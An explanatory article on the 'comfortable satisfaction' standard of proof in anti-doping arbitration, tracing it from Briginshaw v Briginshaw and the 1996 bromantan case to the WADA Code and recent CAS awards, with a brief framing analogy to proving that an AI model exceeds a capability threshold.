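# The Comfortable Satisfaction Standard of Proof in Sports Arbitration and Its Use for AI Capability Findings

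## What is comfortable satisfaction, and where did it come from?

Comfortable satisfaction is the standard of proof in anti-doping cases. A standard of proof is how certain a decision-maker must be before treating an alleged fact as established. Comfortable satisfaction is higher than the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary lawsuit and lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard of a criminal trial. A sports tribunal that is comfortably satisfied that an athlete doped can take away the athlete's medals and impose a ban of several years.

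Sports bodies have had to decide how sure a tribunal should be when much of the evidence comes from a laboratory and the finding can end a career. A regulator that banned AI models above a set level of ability would face a similar decision about how sure it must be, based on its own tests, that a model exceeds that level.

### The institutions and the rule

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), in Lausanne, hears the final appeal in most international doping cases. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) set it up in 1983. Because CAS is not a state court, its power over athletes rests on agreement. Federations write CAS into their rules, and competitors accept those rules in order to compete. Kaufmann-Kohler (1997), the Geneva lawyer who presided over the court's division at the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, reports in *Arbitration and the games* that the entry form for those Games included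 an express acceptance of CAS jurisdiction. The losing party can appeal to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, but only on narrow grounds such as lack of jurisdiction or a breach of due process.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the World Anti-Doping Code (the Code), the rules that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) applies in these cases. WADA is a private foundation under Swiss law with its headquarters in Montreal, according to the CAS award in *CAS 2019/A/6148 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Sun Yang & Fédération Internationale*. The Code dates from 2003, and its 2027 edition replaces the 2021 edition on 1 January 2027. Anti-doping organisations, which include international federations and national agencies, test athletes and bring charges under the Code.

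The burden of proof determines who has to prove a fact, and so who loses if the evidence leaves the tribunal undecided. The book chapter *Legal Constraints on Evidence in Anti-Doping* notes that English lawyers sometimes call it the "risk of non-persuasion". The standard of proof determines how convincing the proof has to be. In a doping case, the anti-doping organisation carries the burden. Suppose the arbitrators think the athlete probably took the drug but are not at all sure. Under the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, the organisation wins because "probably" is enough. It loses under both comfortable satisfaction and proof beyond reasonable doubt, because both require more. But comfortable satisfaction does not require the organisation to remove every reasonable doubt.

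Article 3.1 of the Code sets the burden and standard of proof. National bodies adopt the article in their own rules. New Zealand's version, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, refers to "the Commission" in place of the anti-doping organisation. The Commission has the burden of establishing a violation to the hearing panel's "comfortable satisfaction", "bearing in mind the seriousness of the allegation". In every case the panel must be surer than the ordinary civil standard requires, but it does not have to reach the criminal standard. An official comment adds that it is comparable to the standard applied "in most countries to cases involving professional misconduct", such as hearings at which a doctor or lawyer may lose the right to practise. That comparison is more accurate for some countries and professions than for others.

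The article does not put a number on the standard or explain how a panel should account for the seriousness of the allegation. Lawyers disagree over whether a more serious allegation raises the standard itself or only requires stronger evidence to meet it.

*Legal Constraints on Evidence in Anti-Doping* explains that the Code's rules on evidence work as a set of private agreements, within limits that national law may impose. This allowed sports bodies to choose an unusual standard of proof. Its wording goes back to a hearing at the Atlanta Olympics and, quite probably, to an Australian divorce case of the 1930s.

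### Briginshaw v Briginshaw

Frederick Briginshaw asked the Supreme Court of Victoria to dissolve his marriage to Clarice Briginshaw on the ground of adultery. They had married in 1932 and separated in 1935. In April 1937 she took a job as a hairdresser in Devonport, Tasmania, where she lived at a hotel under her maiden name. On 19 June she met a twenty-one-year-old bank clerk at a dance. They said he drove her back to the hotel, talked with her in the car for about twenty minutes, and kissed her twice. Her husband alleged that they had committed adultery that night.

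The husband's case rested on confessions that other people said they had heard, with no eyewitness or letter to support it. The High Court of Australia heard his appeal in 1938, and its judgment goes through the alleged confessions at length. A friend of his sister, who travelled to Tasmania as a volunteer detective, swore that the clerk had admitted everything to her. A professional inquiry agent swore that the clerk and the wife had both more or less admitted it in later conversations. Both denied it on oath, and neither had signed anything. An independent witness described a further, quite explicit confession by the clerk, but another independent witness to the same conversation denied that he had made it. Neither side called a man named Lamprill, who had also been there.

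The trial judge, Justice Martin, thought that all the witnesses had given their evidence well. "I do not know what to believe," he said. He said that if this were a civil case, he "might well consider that the probabilities were in favour of the petitioner", but he was certainly not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, so he dismissed the petition.

The husband's lawyers argued on appeal that there were only two standards of proof, civil and criminal, and that the judge had wrongly used the criminal one in a civil case. Counsel for the bank clerk replied that there was a third, the standard of the old church courts, which had dealt with adultery before Parliament created a divorce court in 1857. Victoria's Marriage Act told the court to "satisfy itself, so far as it reasonably can" of the facts, and the High Court held that these words did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

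Lawyers remember the case for Dixon J's account of the proof that was required. He said that a tribunal "must feel an actual persuasion" that something happened before finding it as a fact, and cannot rely on "a mere mechanical comparison of probabilities". Outside criminal trials, the persuasion required is "reasonable satisfaction". The seriousness of the allegation, the inherent unlikelihood of the event and the gravity of the consequences of a finding must all affect whether the tribunal is reasonably satisfied. Fairly thin evidence may settle which of two dates an event fell on if both parties agree that it occurred, but the same evidence would not persuade a prudent person that somebody had committed a grave moral wrong. For an allegation of that kind, satisfaction should not come from "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences".

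He added that the common law had "fortunately" developed no third standard of persuasion. Older judges had often said that a party must prove fraud "clearly" or "strictly", but he did not think they had set a standard between the civil and criminal ones. The nature of the issue "necessarily affects the process by which reasonable satisfaction is attained", so the tribunal takes more care in applying the same standard.

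The phrase "comfortable satisfaction" comes from Rich J's judgment, which is much shorter than Dixon J's. Rich J wrote that a charge of adultery requires careful weighing of testimony, close examination of the facts, and a "comfortable satisfaction that the tribunal has reached both a correct and just conclusion". He said that "slender and exiguous proofs" could not produce this satisfaction. Like Dixon J, he did not require the certainty needed for a criminal conviction.

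The appeal failed by four judges to one. Dixon J read the remarks of the trial judge, Martin J, as showing that he had never come to believe in the adultery, so the petition would have failed on either standard. Latham CJ, the Chief Justice, would have ordered a new trial because Martin J had never weighed the evidence by the right test. The judges also differed on the standard, more than the later fame of Dixon J's passage would suggest. Latham CJ applied the ordinary civil standard together with a "rule of prudence", and observed that there is "no mathematical scale" for degrees of conviction. McTiernan J held that a court could not find adultery merely because it thought adultery more probable than not. Starke J saw hardly any gap between the standards where the charge was serious. He thought evidence that left a reasonable doubt about adultery or fraud was much the same as evidence that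 carried no conviction at all.

### The bromantan case

Fifty-eight years later, CAS sent a temporary division to the Olympic Games for the first time. Twelve arbitrators went to Atlanta, ready to decide disputes within 24 hours of an application. On 28 July 1996 the IOC disqualified two Russians, Andrei Korneev and Zakhar Gouliev, after they tested positive for the drug bromantan. Both had won bronze medals, Korneev in the 200 metres breaststroke and Gouliev in Greco-Roman wrestling, according to Deseret News' *Two Russian Athletes Stripped of Medals*. They applied to CAS the next day.

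By the end, nobody disputed that the athletes had taken bromantan, but the parties disagreed about whether it counted as a banned stimulant. The IOC's list of banned drugs did not name it, as The Moscow Times reported at the time in *Russians Fume as 3rd Olympian Disqualified*. The IOC's Medical Commission had learned of the drug only in June, and in July it proposed to treat it as a substance related to the stimulants, which were on the list. The Russian Olympic Committee answered that it had recommended the drug to all its athletes to support their immune systems in Atlanta's heat and humidity.

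Doping.nl's *CAS OG_1996_03 Andrei Korneev vs IOC*, a summary of the award in an online archive of doping decisions, describes circumstances that looked bad for the athletes. Bromantan was made for the Russian military and was not generally available. Russian athletes had apparently used it in secret for years, including at the 1988 and 1992 Games. Korneev and Gouliev had declared their vitamins at doping control but not the bromantan, and the denials continued after the laboratory had found it. The little scientific literature on the drug, all in Russian, would reasonably lead a scientist to think that it had stimulant qualities.

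The panel, made up of Vince Bruce of Australia, Gérard Rasquin of France and Barbara Shycoff of the United States, appointed a scientific expert, who reported within 24 hours and gave evidence twice. On 4 August, the last day of competition, the panel allowed both appeals and set the IOC's decisions aside. It reasoned that secrecy was not evidence of what the drug did in the body. At most, the secrecy showed that the people using bromantan believed it was a stimulant, and they could have been wrong. The scientific evidence did not establish that it was one either. The Associated Press called the ruling a surprise in *Russian Athletes Reinstated* (Roanoke Times, 1996).

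Later CAS awards quote the test in Korneev as requiring the ingredients of the offence to be proved to the Court's "comfortable satisfaction", "having in mind the seriousness of the allegation". According to Doping.nl's summary, the panel cleared the athletes but urged the Russian committee to stop using bromantan at once, "in view of the probability" that it could be classified as a stimulant. If the arbitrators meant "probability" in its usual legal sense, they thought the IOC was more likely right than wrong, and the two men would have lost their medals on the balance of probabilities.

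The accounts of the case differ slightly on what remained unproved. Kaufmann-Kohler writes that the evidence did not show with enough certainty that bromantan "had been used as a stimulant", and that the expert could not rule out that the athletes took it only for their immune systems. According to the archive's summary, it was not proved that bromantan is a stimulant at all. The summary's version fits better with the rest of the award, because the panel reaffirmed strict liability, the principle that an athlete is responsible for a banned substance whatever the reason for taking it. Under that principle, the athletes' purpose should not have mattered.

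Kaufmann-Kohler also ties the required certainty to the penalty, saying there was not enough certainty to justify a sanction as serious as the loss of an Olympic medal. The formula mentions only the seriousness of the allegation, whereas Dixon J had listed both that and the penalty. In doping cases, more serious charges usually carry heavier penalties, though a minor charge can carry a heavy penalty and a serious charge a light one.

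### From Atlanta to the Code

CAS panels are not bound by one another's decisions the way lower courts are bound by higher ones, so a single award by a temporary panel did not create a rule. The formula spread because later panels liked it. The most influential of them decided the case of four Chinese swimmers, all under twenty. In January 1998 the swimmers tested positive for triamterene, a diuretic banned by FINA, the international swimming federation, which suspended them for two years. They blamed Actovegin, a supplement made from calves' blood. A laboratory in Lausanne calculated that, even if Actovegin tablets contained traces of triamterene, a swimmer would have had to swallow about 100,000 of them to produce the amount in the samples.

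The FINA rules set out in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration CAS 98/208 N., J., Y., W. / Fédération Internationale de Natation (FINA)* (1998) cover samples, laboratories and penalties in detail but contain no standard of proof for the federation's case. The panel had to supply one, and did so in a single paragraph. It described the standard as high, "less than criminal standard, but more than the ordinary civil standard", and was "content to adopt" the test from Korneev, which it quoted. The Atlanta formula describes a state of mind without relating it to other standards of proof. The 1998 award went further by placing it between the civil and criminal standards.

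The panel mostly explained why the standard should not be higher. It reasoned that adopting the criminal standard, at least where the charge is not itself a crime, would confuse a state's public law with "the private law of an association". The same reasoning would equally support the ordinary civil standard, since associations are governed by private law and private disputes are normally decided on the balance of probabilities. The award offers little reason for going above that standard, except a remark some paragraphs earlier that the fight against doping is "no excuse for the conviction of innocent persons". The panel also cautioned that fixing the burden and standard of proof does not settle what has to be proved, which also matters to anyone using the standard elsewhere. Under FINA's rules, the federation had to prove only that the substance was present in the swimmer's body. It did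 not have to show intent, and two positive samples were enough to discharge its burden at first sight.

Six months later, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) used almost the same words in *Arbitration CAS 98/211 B. / Fédération Internationale de Natation (FINA)* (1999), the appeal of an Irish swimmer whose urine sample smelled strongly of whisky and contained more alcohol than a person could have drunk. Two of the three arbitrators, Michael Beloff of England and Denis Oswald of Switzerland, had also decided the Chinese swimmers' case.

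WADA put the formula into Article 3.1 of the first Code in 2003, and it has stayed there since. The wording differs slightly from the Korneev formula, with "bearing in mind" replacing "having in mind" and a hearing panel replacing the "Court". The Code also adds a sentence placing the standard above the balance of probabilities and below reasonable doubt, which matches what the 1998 panel said about it. In sports that adopted the Code, arbitrators now had to apply a test that they had previously chosen to use.

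The link between the Code and Atlanta is therefore well documented. The 1998 award quotes Korneev by name, and the Code repeats the quotation nearly word for word. Two of the Atlanta arbitrators, Beloff and Mingzhong Su of China, also sat in the Chinese swimmers' case two years later. Kaufmann-Kohler records that all the Atlanta arbitrators had met daily to work out a common approach to general questions.

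The link between Atlanta and Briginshaw is an inference, though a reasonable one. Rich J had used the phrase in the same sense, an Australian sat on the Korneev panel, and the second half of the formula looks like a compressed version of Dixon J's remark about serious allegations. However, neither Kaufmann-Kohler nor Doping.nl mentions Briginshaw in describing the case, and the 1998 panel that adopted the test cited Korneev and nothing earlier. An Australian lawyer who used the words "comfortable satisfaction" in 1996 very likely got them from Briginshaw, directly or at second hand. That is still a guess, and it does not show that the panel meant to adopt the Australian doctrine along with the phrase.

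CAS plainly did not adopt Briginshaw in every respect. Dixon J was describing how a court should reach the ordinary civil standard when the charge is grave, and he was glad that the common law had no third standard of proof. The Code sets one and applies it in all cases, so an arbitrator who turns to Briginshaw for help with Article 3.1 has to allow for that difference.

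## Who must prove what, and to which standard, in a doping case?

Suppose a rower called Marta gives a urine sample at her home in February 2027, and a laboratory finds a trace of an anabolic steroid in it. She says she has never heard of the drug. She and the anti-doping organisation will each have to prove several things, and the standard of proof depends on who is proving what.

### From the laboratory report to the hearing

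The laboratory's report is an adverse analytical finding. The organisation first checks whether Marta has a medical exemption and whether anyone has obviously broken the rules on testing or laboratory work. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* then requires it to provisionally suspend her when it notifies her, because her steroid is not a "Specified Substance", the Code's term for drugs that athletes are more likely to have taken for reasons unrelated to performance. The organisation does not have to prove anything to a tribunal before she stops competing.

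Marta can apply to have the suspension lifted. She must show that the case is "likely" to end well for her, for instance with a finding that she committed no violation or was not at fault. A comment to Article 7.4.1 of the 2027 Code defines "likely" as "a well-founded assertion", a standard "somewhat less than balance of probability" but well above mere possibility. This is lower than the better-than-even odds most people would take the word to mean. She needs concrete evidence to support the assertion. If Marta found the steroid in a tub of protein powder, she might be able to row again before her hearing, even though the panel could still decide that the powder was probably not the source.

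At the hearing, the organisation has to prove the violation to the panel's comfortable satisfaction. The standard is high, but as in the Chinese swimmers' case, the organisation only has to prove that the drug was present, whatever the athlete intended. The collectors divided Marta's sample into an A and a B bottle. If the B bottle confirms the A bottle's result, or if Marta waives the second analysis, that is sufficient proof under the Code. The amount is irrelevant unless WADA has set a decision limit for the substance. The tribunal in the tennis player Jannik Sinner's case applied the same rules (International Tennis Integrity Agency, ITIA, 2024). It had to be comfortably satisfied of every element of the charge, but the agency did not have to prove where the drug came from.

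Marta could attack the laboratory's work instead. The Code presumes that the laboratory's methods are scientifically valid and that its staff followed the International Standard for Laboratories, the rulebook for accredited laboratories. Suppose her lawyer finds a four-hour gap in the record of who had her sample. She must prove, on the balance of probability, that the laboratory departed from the rulebook. She must then show that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the positive result, which WADA describes in a comment as a somewhat lower standard. An unsigned form would not be enough, because a missing signature cannot cause a positive result. The gap might be enough if somebody could have mixed up two athletes' bottles during it.

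If Marta proves this, the burden moves to the organisation, which must prove to comfortable satisfaction that the departure did not cause the result. The Code applies the same rule to certain mistakes outside the laboratory, including mistakes in collecting the sample and failure to tell the athlete when the B bottle will be opened. If the athlete was not told, the organisation could meet its burden by showing that an independent witness watched the opening and the analysis and saw nothing irregular. An athlete who alleges a "fundamental" breach of the rules must still show that it could reasonably have caused the finding.

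Once the organisation has proved the violation, the default ban for Marta's drug is four years. To reduce it, she will normally have to prove where the steroid came from and that she did not take it intentionally. "Intentional" is broader here than in ordinary speech, covering both an athlete who knew she was breaking the rules and one who knew there was a significant risk of breaking them and "manifestly disregarded" it. Lawyers call the second recklessness or indirect intent.

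| What is at issue | Who must prove it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The case is likely to end well for the athlete, so the provisional suspension should end | Athlete | "Likely", somewhat below the balance of probability |
| The substance was in the sample | Anti-doping organisation | Comfortable satisfaction |
| The laboratory departed from its rules | Athlete | Balance of probability |
| The departure explains the result | Athlete | "Could reasonably have caused" |
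| The departure did not cause the result | Anti-doping organisation | Comfortable satisfaction |
| The source of the substance, and lack of intent when the source is known | Athlete | Balance of probability |
| Lack of intent when the source is unknown, from 2027 | Athlete | Comfortable satisfaction, with reliable scientific evidence |

If Marta's drug had been a Specified Substance, the ban would have started at two years, and the organisation could have raised it to four only by proving intent.

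### Why the argument is usually about intent

In practice, the organisation can often prove the violation quickly. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Japan Anti-Doping Agency & Masaki Toyoda*, the arbitrator, Heiner Kahlert, dealt with the violation in one paragraph. Nobody disputed that both samples from Toyoda, a Japanese hurdler, contained a metabolite of the steroid trenbolone (a substance the body makes from it). The rest of Kahlert's reasoning on the merits was about the sanction.

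In *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Swimming Australia, Sport Integrity Australia & Shayna Jack*, decided in September 2021, a Court of Arbitration for Sport panel explained that an athlete needs only the balance of probability on that question because the panel is reducing the consequences of a violation. Comfortable satisfaction is the standard for imposing a disciplinary measure.

An athlete is banned for four years rather than two if she doped deliberately or recklessly. This is the most damaging part of the accusation, but for drugs like Marta's the organisation never has to prove it. The organisation proves with high confidence that a steroid was in her urine. If she cannot then show that she did not dope deliberately or recklessly, she gets the sanction for intentional doping. The panel in Jack's case insisted that a four-year ban is not a verdict of cheating. That is legally correct,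 though few newspaper readers would draw the distinction.

### What "more likely than not" demands

In February 2012 CAS banned the Spanish cyclist Alberto Contador for two years and stripped him of his 2010 Tour de France title. He had tested positive for a trace of clenbuterol, which he said came from a steak. The panel thought a contaminated food supplement was a more likely source than the steak or the blood transfusion that WADA suspected. Contador lost because he had to prove that the steak was the source and failed to do so.

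Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) arbitrator Kahlert cites Contador's case among the awards that allow an athlete to establish a fact by showing that it is the most likely of several explanations. Most CAS panels instead require a probability above 50 per cent. Suppose a panel puts the chance of contaminated meat at 40 per cent, of a contaminated supplement at 35 per cent and of deliberate doping at 25 per cent. Meat is the most likely source, but its probability is below 50 per cent, so the athlete would establish it as the source under the first approach but not under the second. The two approaches agree about intent because, as Kahlert pointed out, a violation was either intentional or it was not, and the more likely of two possibilities always has a probability above 50 per cent. Here the innocent explanations add up to 75 per cent, so the athlete could prove that she did not dope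 intentionally without being able to say what happened.

Real panels do not have percentages like these, and the arbitrators in Jack's case distrusted attempts to create them. They cited the motorcycle racer Andrea Iannone, who said that he had probably eaten a certain kind of meat, that it had probably come from a certain supplier, that it had probably been contaminated, and that the countries concerned had a problem with steroids in livestock. Even if each claim is probable, it may be improbable that all of them are true. If four independent claims are each 60 per cent likely, the probability that all four are true is about 13 per cent.

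Kahlert also uses Contador's case to explain that when an athlete must prove a negative, such as a lack of intent, Swiss law expects the other side to cooperate. WADA does not have to prove an alternative theory, but if it cannot offer a plausible one, the athlete's task becomes easier.

### The narrowest of corridors

CAS panels have mostly accepted that an athlete can disprove intent without proving the source of the substance, while warning that hardly anyone will manage it. Their usual phrase is that such an athlete has only "the narrowest of corridors" to pass through. WADA's lawyers traced the phrase to an award in a case filed in 2016, and a panel repeated it in the case of the javelin thrower Ihab Abdelrahman, who failed to disprove intent.

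Shayna Jack, an Australian relay swimmer, tested positive for Ligandrol, a muscle-building drug, in June 2019. An arbitrator in Sydney reduced her ban to two years, mainly because he believed her. He said he had seen few witnesses as impressive in his forty years as an advocate. WADA and Sport Integrity Australia, the national anti-doping agency, appealed.

The three arbitrators on appeal, Jan Paulsson, Richard McLaren and Michael Beloff, thought the Sydney arbitrator had relied too much on the athlete's manner and character. Guilty athletes protest as loudly as innocent ones, they said, and a nervous teenager speaking through an interpreter may sound like a liar. They recalled the American cyclist Floyd Landis, who raised nearly half a million dollars from supporters to fight his doping case and then admitted to years of doping.

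They nevertheless upheld the two-year ban after weighing the evidence again. The amount of Ligandrol was too small to have any effect. A hair test, for which Jack paid A$6,000, showed no long-term use. She had lost a little weight, her sprint times had not improved, and she had already won a place in the national relay teams. The arbitrators saw no reason for her to risk that place by taking a black-market drug, and they dismissed as speculation WADA's theory that she took it to recover between races. They were troubled that her partner, who shared her supplements, had not given evidence. They described the result as close, and only a majority agreed with it on recklessness.

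They also wrote that the less certain the source of the substance is, the more implausible an athlete must show intent and recklessness to be. As an example of other evidence making up for an uncertain source, they cited Contador, who had tested negative on the days before and after his positive test. They said this allowed a panel to accept his plea for a reduction. In fact, he received the standard two-year ban, so his case better shows how hard it is to prove a source than how to succeed without proving one.

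### Two positive tests for trenbolone

Masaki Toyoda's case shows how much weight a panel may give to a suspected source of a banned substance when the athlete cannot prove it. Testers took a sample at his home on 19 May 2022, and the laboratory estimated that it contained 1.4 nanograms per millilitre of a trenbolone metabolite. The laboratory's head said that intentional use for bodybuilding would produce around 50 or 100. Toyoda suspected beef liver imported from Australia, where farmers may give cattle trenbolone.

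Japan allows up to 10 nanograms of trenbolone per gram of liver, so Toyoda's expert calculated that a 200-gram portion could contain 2 micrograms. About half of that would leave the body in urine within 24 hours. In a litre of urine, that gives 1 nanogram per millilitre, which is not far from 1.4. WADA's expert, Christiane Ayotte, objected that liver actually contains much less trenbolone than the legal limit. Canadian inspectors had tested 1,725 beef livers and found the metabolite in 115, never above 6 nanograms per gram. Even at 6 nanograms per gram, the 220 grams that Toyoda said he usually ate would produce only about 0.7 nanograms per millilitre by the same calculation. The Tokyo laboratory had also reported only six positive tests for trenbolone in almost ten years, which would be surprising if contaminated meat were common in Japan.

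Kahlert concluded that contaminated liver was possible but "not very likely" as the source. Toyoda could not even say whether he had eaten liver the day before the test, but Kahlert still took the explanation into account. He compared the evidence to the strands of a cable, which may hold together even if each would break alone. He also rejected WADA's argument that an athlete's denials, clean record and lack of motive carry no weight in principle. He thought Toyoda's testimony deserved some weight, partly because Toyoda readily admitted what he could not remember. *Rethinking the Burden of Proof for 'Not Intentional' Doping Cases*, an article on the award by the Japanese sports lawyer Sugiyama, reports that Toyoda proved lack of intent without establishing the source. His two-year ban therefore stood.

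Erriyon Knighton, an American sprinter, tested positive for the same metabolite in March 2024 and blamed oxtail from a restaurant in Florida. A sole arbitrator in the United States believed him and imposed no ban. The arbitrator ruled that Knighton had "sustained his burden of proof" and bore no fault, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's award, which quotes the ruling. The newspaper Dawn reported that this cleared him in time for the Paris Olympics. The US Anti-Doping Agency did not appeal, even though, according to WADA, its own experts had given evidence that contamination was implausible.

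WADA and World Athletics, the sport's international federation, appealed. They called the meat explanation "statistically impossible", according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. In September 2025 a three-member panel banned Knighton for four years. *Erriyon Knighton banned four years for doping*, in Athletics Illustrated, says the panel agreed that he had not established the source. *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld* (张, 2026), from the Xinhua news agency, adds that the panel found too little evidence that imported oxtail was likely to contain enough trenbolone to explain the test result. The Swiss Federal Tribunal dismissed Knighton's appeal in December 2026, but its narrow review did not settle the argument about oxtail.

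Proving the source of the drug mattered more to Knighton's case than to Toyoda's, because the Code's definition of "no fault" requires an athlete to show how the drug entered his body. Toyoda was only defending a two-year ban and had to disprove intent. Neither man could prove that contaminated meat was responsible, yet Knighton's ban was twice as long. An athlete with a similar result would have trouble predicting the outcome from these two cases. Kahlert also found some support in two earlier rulings that had accepted contaminated beef as the source of trenbolone. One was Knighton's American ruling, which CAS has overturned.

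### The new rule for an unknown source

Until the end of 2026, the warning about the narrow corridor appears in the Code only as a comment. It says that an athlete who cannot show the source is "highly unlikely" to disprove intent, but it leaves the standard at the balance of probability. Under Article 10.2.1.3 of the 2027 Code, if Marta cannot show how the steroid entered her body, she must prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, "based on reliable scientific evidence", that the violation was not compatible with intentional use. If she does, the panel may reduce her ban from four years to two, but it cannot go lower on the ground that she was not much at fault.

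An athlete who can show the source of the drug needs to disprove intent only on the balance of probability to reduce the ban to two years, and she can then argue for less. According to *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a guide to the changes by the law firm Bird & Bird, an athlete who proves the source but cannot disprove intent gets three years if she shows that she took the drug in a context unrelated to sport.

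The comment to the new article gives examples of scientific evidence that could be enough. One is an amount too small to have a therapeutic effect, together with a metabolic profile showing that the drug entered the body very recently. Another is a set of earlier or later samples proving that the trace was not left over from a larger dose. The comment also lists evidence that cannot justify a reduction without such science, including a history of negative tests, stable weight and results, lack of motive, and testimony from the athlete and her supporters. Hair tests are "unlikely" to count as reliable.

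Much of that list resembles the evidence in Jack's award. She relied on a hair test, her weight, her results, her lack of motive and the small amount of the drug. Only the small amount is among the comment's examples of good evidence, and it must be accompanied by a metabolic profile. She won by a majority on the balance of probability, so she would very probably lose under the new rule. Toyoda would probably lose too, unless he could find scientific evidence of another kind.

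WADA first proposed a harsher rule. According to Sport Integrity Australia's *Code summary of major changes*, an athlete who met the same demanding test would still have served a three-year ban under the draft.

### Is the higher standard for the athlete justified?

Much of the case for the rule is in the Jack award itself. If a panel can find lack of intent without knowing what happened, a lot may depend on whether the arbitrators like the athlete. The comment's requirement of scientific evidence makes charm less useful to a liar and protects honest athletes who make bad witnesses from being compared with charming ones. It also addresses a worry that WADA's lawyer Ross Wenzel raised in that case, that a guilty athlete can pay for any number of investigations into restaurants and supplements, knowing that none will find the real source, and then present the effort as a sign of innocence.

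Supporters of the rule could also point to the long jumper Jarrion Lawson, another athlete who blamed beef for a positive trenbolone test. His panel cleared him, saying it would be unfair to reject his explanation even if science put its likelihood below 50 per cent. Jonathan Taylor, a lawyer who had chaired a WADA compliance committee, objected that the test results were equally consistent with regular small doses and contaminated meat. The Court of Arbitration for Sport panel in Jack's case recorded his warning that Lawson's award had opened the "floodgates". WADA similarly argued against Toyoda that athletes themselves had asked for the four-year ban when the Code introduced it in 2015, and that easy reductions would make it the exception.

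An athlete who swallowed a drug by accident may not know when or where it happened. Toyoda learned of his result more than a month after the test, when any liver he might have eaten was gone. His lawyers also cited a concern from an earlier revision of the Code that as laboratories detect smaller traces, they will catch more people who never meant to take anything. Sport Integrity Australia had prosecuted Jack and appealed against her shorter ban, but its response to WADA's consultation, *2027 Code and IS Update Process*, opposed making athletes rely on scientific evidence to rule out intent. It did agree that panels needed a more consistent approach.

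Athletes may also need luck to have suitable evidence. Contador had negative tests on either side of his positive one because he was riding the Tour de France. Jack's previous test was thirty days earlier and Toyoda's was nearly twelve weeks earlier, and athletes do not choose when they are tested. Jack also faced a lack of research, since nobody seemed to have studied Ligandrol in women. The appeal panel reasonably said that missing research should not be treated as evidence in her favour. Under the new rule, though, it counts against the athlete, however strong the rest of her case is.

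The new article requires evidence that does not depend on the witness, and it also requires that evidence to meet a higher standard. The arguments for the article mostly support only the first change. The danger of being fooled by a likeable witness is a good reason to require independent evidence, but it does not explain why the standard must also be higher. Suppose Marta produces a metabolic profile, and her panel decides from the science alone that accidental exposure is somewhat more probable than doping. She would still be banned for four years, while a rower who proved both her source and her lack of intent to the same degree of probability would serve two years at most. WADA could answer that a known source gives the panel something definite to check, such as a tub of powder that a laboratory can test. That is partly true, but as the Jack panel noticed, the athlete may have put the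 drug in the tub after the positive test.

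## Does the bar rise with the seriousness of the allegation, or only the evidence needed?

When an anti-doping organisation has to prove something, the Code requires the panel to bear in mind "the seriousness of the allegation". Suppose the organisation charges Marta with using a steroid once, and charges her coach with injecting it into a squad of teenagers for years. The coach's charge is more serious, but lawyers disagree about how a panel should take that into account.

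Some think the panel must be more certain to find against the coach than against Marta, perhaps 95 per cent sure rather than 75. Others think it should be equally sure in both cases, say 80 per cent, but that it needs more cogent evidence to be that sure about the coach, meaning evidence that more strongly supports the allegation. Hardly any coaches inject teenagers, so it takes more to convince a sensible person that this one did. The percentages are illustrative, since no CAS rule puts a figure on comfortable satisfaction.

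The choice affects how often panels condemn innocent people. A sliding standard makes such mistakes rarer as the charges become more serious. With a fixed standard of 80 per cent, a panel that is only just persuaded has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, whether the case is the coach's or Marta's.

### What CAS panels have written

The wording of Article 3.1 fits both views. The words "bearing in mind" suggest that graver charges require greater satisfaction. The article also puts the standard between the civil and criminal ones "in all cases", which could mean either a fixed point between the two or a range within which the standard may move.

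Some panels have clearly treated the bar itself as movable. In 2005, the arbitrators in the case of the American sprinter Tim Montgomery wrote that a more serious allegation requires a higher degree of probability. They saw no practical difference between comfortable satisfaction and proof beyond reasonable doubt for charges as grave as his. Kaufmann-Kohler reasons similarly in her account of the bromantan case, where she judges how much certainty is required in light of the loss of an Olympic medal.

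In June 2022, the CAS panel in *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. International Canoe Federation (ICF) & Nikolay Lipkin* held that graver allegations need more cogent evidence but that, "contrary to what is often asserted, the standard itself does not change". WADA had appealed the canoe federation's decision not to charge Lipkin, a Russian kayaker. The panel reasoned that serious allegations need better evidence because they are less likely to be true and have worse consequences.

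An earlier panel took the same view in Cesare v UEFA, a football case filed in 2018. The wording seems to come from an appeal by an America's Cup sailor, described in LawInSport's *Sailing through sports disciplinary proceedings*. A majority of the panel in that appeal was comfortably satisfied that the sailor had broken the rules by ordering extra weight for part of the boat. The panel upheld the finding but cut the ban from three years to 18 months. Arbitrators in a disciplinary case can therefore also reflect the seriousness of the allegation in the penalty, whatever effect they think it has on the proof.

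Both views can persist at CAS because no panel can overrule another. Ioannidis (2020), in *How a system of judicial precedent may help the rights of athletes*, argues that panels nevertheless follow a system of precedent "silently". He cites an award in the case of several American relay runners, where the panel said that anyone who wants it to depart from earlier awards must offer persuasive arguments. On this question, though, a lawyer can cite earlier awards for either view.

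### How Australian and English courts answered

Courts in Australia and England have argued about this question for decades. In Rejfek v McElroy, a 1965 fraud case, the High Court of Australia said that the "degree of satisfaction" required by the civil standard may vary, and that the need for clear proof of fraud reflects this. Sterling Law's *Refjek v. Mcilroy* reproduces the passage. Read alone, it suggests that the standard itself rises with the seriousness of the allegation.

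The same court was more careful in Neat Holdings v Karajan Holdings in 1992. Four judges said that the civil standard remains the balance of probabilities even when one party accuses the other of fraud or a crime, though the strength of the evidence needed to meet it may vary. They said that earlier judges who demanded "clear", "cogent" or "strict" proof of fraud were reflecting "a conventional perception" that people do not ordinarily commit fraud or crimes, and a judicial habit of not making such findings lightly, rather than describing a different standard.

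The perception is about how likely the conduct is, while the habit is more about how a finding affects the person. The court did not separate them, but the two reasons the Lipkin panel gave thirty years later divide in much the same way. The judgment did not end the argument in Australia. Stratton (2019), in the University of New South Wales Law Journal, still records rival views of how a party must prove serious allegations.

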